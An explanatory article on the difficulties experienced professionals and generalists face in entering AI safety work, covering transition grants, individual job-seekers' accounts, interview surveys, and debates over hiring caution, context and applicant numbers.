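BlueDot hired an engineer in Christchurch after he had taught its material at his university. He tells newcomers to expect about a year of study and job-hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. A year looks optimistic for research. Byrnes worked in his spare time for about two years before winning his first grant, and Artyom K had not reported a laboratory job after more than three years. A year may be more realistic for an experienced programmer who wants to build evaluations, or tests of AI models, since the engineer lists these among the skills most in demand, along with operations and research management. Such a programmer should still expect coding interviews for programmes like MATS and ARENA, and has to pass them without a language model, even though people now use one for most real work.

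Byrnes and Möhn each depended for funding on one established researcher who liked his work, and a commenter welcomed Byrnes to the "small family of people funded by Beth". Newcomers can now apply to Coefficient Giving or BlueDot for career transition grants. The Christchurch engineer thinks Coefficient Giving's grants often suit mid-career people best. But far more people now want to get in, and Transformer reported a twentyfold rise in MATS applications. A transition grant also pays only for the first stage. In early 2026 a former communications manager at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a long background in software, had turned to full-time alignment research under an experienced researcher's guidance. Even with those contacts, the former manager was spending more time studying than producing new ideas, and was still waiting to hear about a grant application.

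## Those still looking, and the dispute over why they are turned away

Emily Marais, the freelance web designer, turned to AI safety in late 2025, already worried about what AI was doing to her trade. Two career advice services told her that the field needed her skills, although she rarely saw them listed on job boards. By 9 June 2026 she had spent six months treating her paid work "like a side project" and had nearly finished two volunteer projects. She ran user research for AISafety.com and led a redesign of its events page, and she also rebranded and rebuilt the whole IAIGA.org site. People at EA Global in London had just told her again that the field needed her. She had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work.

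Her main complaint was the effort required. As a freelancer she was used to working without a roadmap, but she suspected that many of the people the field says it needs would give up sooner. Some who replied had been looking for longer. One had spent more than six months seeking an operations job and had been unemployed for 15 months. A hardware specialist, commenting on an earlier post, had put in 5 to 15 hours a week for two years and still had no offer that met his own standard.

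### Writing in public and working for nothing

People kept advising Marais to write publicly, to show that she could think clearly and cared about the problem. She thought this made sense for communications staff but was a poor use of most other people's time. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared her doubts. He thought applicants should show success in the work they were applying for, which usually isn't writing. He could imagine a recruiter showing it by writing about recruitment, though.

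Another commenter argued that this kind of hiring filters out good engineers and project managers but favours communications specialists, because they know how to signal the right things to an unfamiliar group. But Cathy Bogaart, who has over 20 years' experience in communications, had followed much the same path as Marais and hadn't found the shortage she had heard about either.

Marais had also heard "whispers of exploitation". Many people are worried about AI, they have to work for free before anyone will pay them, and the field expects them to make sacrifices. She didn't object to any one of these, but thought that together they made it easy to take advantage of people. Karen Maria Alston, another generalist, asked whether the system favours people who can afford a long period of uncertainty over those who would contribute most. One of Alston's mentors was leaving the field because she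 had a family and needed an income.

Grants can replace some of this unpaid work. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000, and BlueDot aims to decide in about two weeks. It has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. Applicants must show that they are already making progress, although achievements in an earlier career can count. They must also work on the transition full-time, so Marais would probably have had to give up her commercial clients. BlueDot's *Grants* also include Rapid Grants of up to $20,000. BlueDot has awarded 1,359 of these, averaging about $3,200 each.

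In *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers*, published nine days after her first post, Marais wrote that she had checked her email immediately after posting it and found her first offer of paid work in the field. She thought she would probably still have had no offer if she had wanted a full-time job, because an organisation risks little by paying a freelancer for a couple of days. As of November 2026, Marais had not reported on the EA Forum how the work went.

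Her route may not suit other generalists. Josh Davidoff, who works for a foundation outside effective altruism, replied that freelancing fits tasks with a clear end and standard of quality, such as web design. Someone inside the organisation still has to define the task. A freelancer is also badly placed to raise the internal tensions and muddled priorities that a good permanent generalist would notice and fix. Bogaart, who already freelances, found suitable contracts "few and far between" and warned that some clients don't pay.

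### What other experienced applicants reported

A small team of generalists, who were themselves trying to enter AI safety, published two rounds of interviews in 2026. The second had 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to make the move and seven with people who ran organisations or worked on matching candidates to jobs. The professionals had about 15 years' experience on average, and 13 people called this the most complicated career change they had attempted.

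One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. This was more than the applicant would have faced for a higher-level job in another industry. Another applicant spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know the work the applicant had submitted.

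Seven of the professionals no longer felt that continuing was sustainable. Three had won career transition grants or paid fellowships. Five had worked on building something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three more were considering it.

These numbers can't establish a dropout or success rate because the sample is small and the team did not separate people who had already found work from those still trying. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the team's first article, about how hard it is for generalists to get in, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond. The interviews do show that people from fields other than web design share Marais's complaints.

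### Do applicants lack context?

In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (2025), Gergő Gáspár argues that many of these people have the skills but lack the context. The dozens he had talked to at conferences had typically taken an introductory course, applied for highly selective jobs, and been rejected early without being told why. One highly skilled newcomer could not understand being rejected in the first round for chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, but told Gáspár "Oh, I get it now" after going to an EA Global conference.

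Gáspár's list of what counts as context includes more than twenty terms, at least half a dozen books, the field's leading thinkers and their opponents, and the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. For senior jobs, he expects employers to prefer a less experienced person with context to an older newcomer who might argue with them about which risks matter.

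Geoffrey Miller, a commenter, thought this overlooked plain ageism, which he said he had often encountered in effective altruism. Gruban, who had just turned 50, replied that he couldn't relate to this and that people were receptive to his ideas if he was open to theirs. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, said he didn't mind whether applicants knew the in-group language, people or events, but he did need them to take AI risk seriously and to have thought about how soon very powerful AI might arrive. He warned job-seekers that he might be in a minority.

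Admissions to the Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in Berkeley for experienced professionals, provide some support for Gáspár's view. The workshop received over 700 applications for its first cohort, in September 2026, and rejected most of them even after adding places. Jacob, one of the organisers, wrote that most of the unsuccessful applicants had not absorbed the field's priorities. The organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could state those priorities clearly.

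That suggests context is scarce even among experienced people who are keen enough to apply. It doesn't show that people without context would do a job badly, because the organisers had chosen to select for it. Requiring context was also awkward for a workshop partly meant to provide it.

Much depends on how quickly people can learn about AI safety. In the interview team's first round of seven interviews and one written reply, several participants from AI safety organisations said a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person picked up enough context within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. A reader who had run a small AI safety group was "pretty skeptical"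 that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring.

Gáspár thinks people can gain context "pretty fast", so his view is closer to these employers' than it first appears. He expects context to matter less in operations and communications than in field-building, strategy and management. Tom Rowlands of Open Philanthropy, speaking for himself, added that some senior jobs take much longer to prepare for. A grantmaker, for example, may need to know the strengths and weaknesses of competing strategies for reducing risk.

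Lack of context is therefore a good reason to turn down a would-be grantmaker, but a weak reason to reject an operations manager before the first interview. It is also a poor explanation of Marais's difficulties, since redesigning an events page requires little knowledge of AI risk.

### Are employers too cautious?

Many applicants put more of the blame on employers. Three organisations in the second round of interviews admitted that they found outside credentials hard to evaluate. A reader with over 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for work on AI. She replied that public health workers constantly have to act on new problems with too little information.

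Seven of the professionals also thought hiring in the field was very cautious, and the team heard of employers who would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. A reader who had worked in financial services said firms there accept some bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving jobs unfilled.

Employers do have reasons for caution. Lateral's organisers point out that organisations usually look for experienced people when the stakes are high, and that a poor leader can quickly sink a small organisation. Gáspár adds that funders may treat a dismissal as a warning sign. One organisation in the interviews also found that candidates with strong operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well.

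That is a good argument for work trials, but not for screening applicants early on by their vocabulary or conference attendance. Lateral's organisers think hiring rounds rely heavily on in-group signals that correlate with impact but don't necessarily cause it. They also think that refusing to take chances on people may be sensible for each organisation but bad for the field. A long process isn't always careful either, as in the case of the applicant whose last interviewer didn't know their work.

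### Too few programmes, or a useful filter?

Another explanation is the lack of programmes for experienced generalists. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, April 2026) counted around 20 research fellowships that would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, and roughly seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with about 300 fellows in total. Lateral's organisers summarise the route for an operations person as a BlueDot course followed by "get hired, somehow".

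Topaz and her co-writers announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme with 15 to 30 places. But they had ambitious junior people in mind, and residents had to work from an office in Berkeley. When someone involved in running it mentioned it to Marais, she said she would love to see opportunities that didn't mean relocating for months. More programmes would help people like her become credible candidates, but they would also add to the number of applicants unless employers hired more people.

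Some people think the difficulty does some good. A commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* thought it might filter for committed people, but conceded that family obligations stop some committed people too. Marais herself wondered whether it was partly fair to select for a tolerance for uncertainty, since the field relies on a fairly small pool of donors.

One of her readers, who works in communications, thought employers demanded far too much proof of commitment for generalist jobs. The reader understood why a research programme would worry about training someone who then goes to build more powerful AI, but saw little risk of that from a web designer or an HR manager. Requiring such proof also favours people with savings, and Alston's mentor could not provide it for lack of income. An employer would learn more about a candidate from a paid trial than from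 another six months of volunteering, and the candidate would give up less.

### Hundreds of applicants and nobody to hire

Employers who say they are short of people are looking for a narrow range of candidates. In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot reports that hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They did not insist on years in AI safety, but they did want an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere. BlueDot has an interest in this diagnosis because it presents its own free course as the way to get the missing context. In the first round of interviews, the participant who had done the most hiring named non-profit experience as the strongest signal for operations jobs.

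Few applicants have both the right experience and the right context. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek describes employers choosing between juniors who share the mission and seniors who don't. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, one in ten has the right experience and one in ten has the right context. If the two are unrelated, only five people will have both. The real overlap is probably smaller, because someone who has spent 20 years in another industry has had less time to learn about this one. The employer therefore sees a shortage while rejecting at least 45 experienced people.

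Topaz and her co-writers report that non-research jobs often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements. One employer in the interviews, however, routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to go further. An employer with five or fewer suitable applicants faces a real shortage, while one with 20 is turning away good people for lack of jobs. Both probably happen, depending on the job, and nobody has published figures that show which is more common.

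A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* described the second situation. An employer with 300 to 500 applicants can hire the very best, and others who are about as capable eventually find work elsewhere. Some people think the underlying problem is money. One argued on LessWrong that building people's skills faster wouldn't help much, because there aren't many senior jobs for them.

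The totals also count the same people many times. If 1,000 people each applied for 20 of the same 40 jobs, each job would get 500 applications on average, and 960 people would get no job even if all of them were excellent. Lateral's organisers add that rejections are correlated because employers look for similar things. Sending more applications therefore helps less than it would if the outcomes were independent.

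Vague advertisements bring in still more people. The reader who worked in communications told Marais that organisations should stop saying they are short of generalists and say they are short of highly skilled ones. West asked how he could put that in an advertisement. He thought that "senior" suggests age as well as skill, and that asking for people who have done exactly the same job rules out too many. Asking trusted contacts for names works, but then he never hires anyone from outside his circle.

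Gáspár guesses that 30–50% of paid jobs in the movement are filled without an open hiring round. Conor Barnes, replying to him, puts the share at over 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. These are impressions rather than data, but if Barnes is roughly right, experienced people see a far smaller share of the jobs that suit them than juniors do.

### How much to apply

Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. It tells readers to expect rejections, since some jobs attract over a thousand applicants. One successful client set a target of five rejections and five unanswered LinkedIn messages a month. Successif also warns that more study can become a comfortable way to put off applying. The satirical post *Always think never apply* mocks the same habit.

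But Successif thinks networking works much better than applying for twenty jobs with hundreds of candidates each, and cites a client who talked to about 100 people before someone referred them for a suitable job. That fits Barnes's estimate and how Chapman got his job after 50 rejections.

Denis, a senior professional who has been on both sides of hiring, wants people to apply for fewer jobs with a better chance at each. This is mostly a request to employers. He wants them to publish firm criteria, stop encouraging people who don't meet them, cut the first form to ten minutes and give someone reasonably good a three-month trial. The interview team's arithmetic supports him. If 500 people each spend four hours on an application, only four of those 2,000 hours lead to a job.

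Applicants can't shorten the forms, but they can apply more selectively and carefully. Jacob advises people to explain their reasoning plainly and in their own words. He found that text from a language model hurt the better applicants most because it made them sound like everyone else.

*Stop applying and get to work* (2025) goes furthest. Its writer began a full-time search in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly on applications before giving up on them. The writer recommends choosing a risk and one to three ways to reduce it, finding out who is already working on them, and offering those people specific help for free. The advice is only for people who can motivate themselves and have enough money to live on. The EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap food and lodging, supported the writer's own work.

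Commenters raised several problems with it. Some had seen people pressed to leave paid work or study when this would have put their families in financial trouble. One reader suggested that organisations link to the post in their rejection emails, but another thought this would feel exploitative, as if the organisation were asking people to do the same work unpaid. Policy work is also hard to start without contacts, and a beginner can do harm. Applying also has benefits. One person became a better writer through work tests and got useful feedback, though only applicants who pass the first round reach that stage.

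For someone with a mortgage or children, small paid contracts look better than unlimited applications or unlimited free work, if their work can be split into projects as Marais's can. Others will have to fit projects around a job. One commenter who couldn't afford to quit had organised mentoring programmes and led an AI Safety Camp project part-time, while still applying for jobs that seemed a good fit. The commenter suggested spending 80% of one's available time on projects and 20% on applications, but admitted that the numbers were random.
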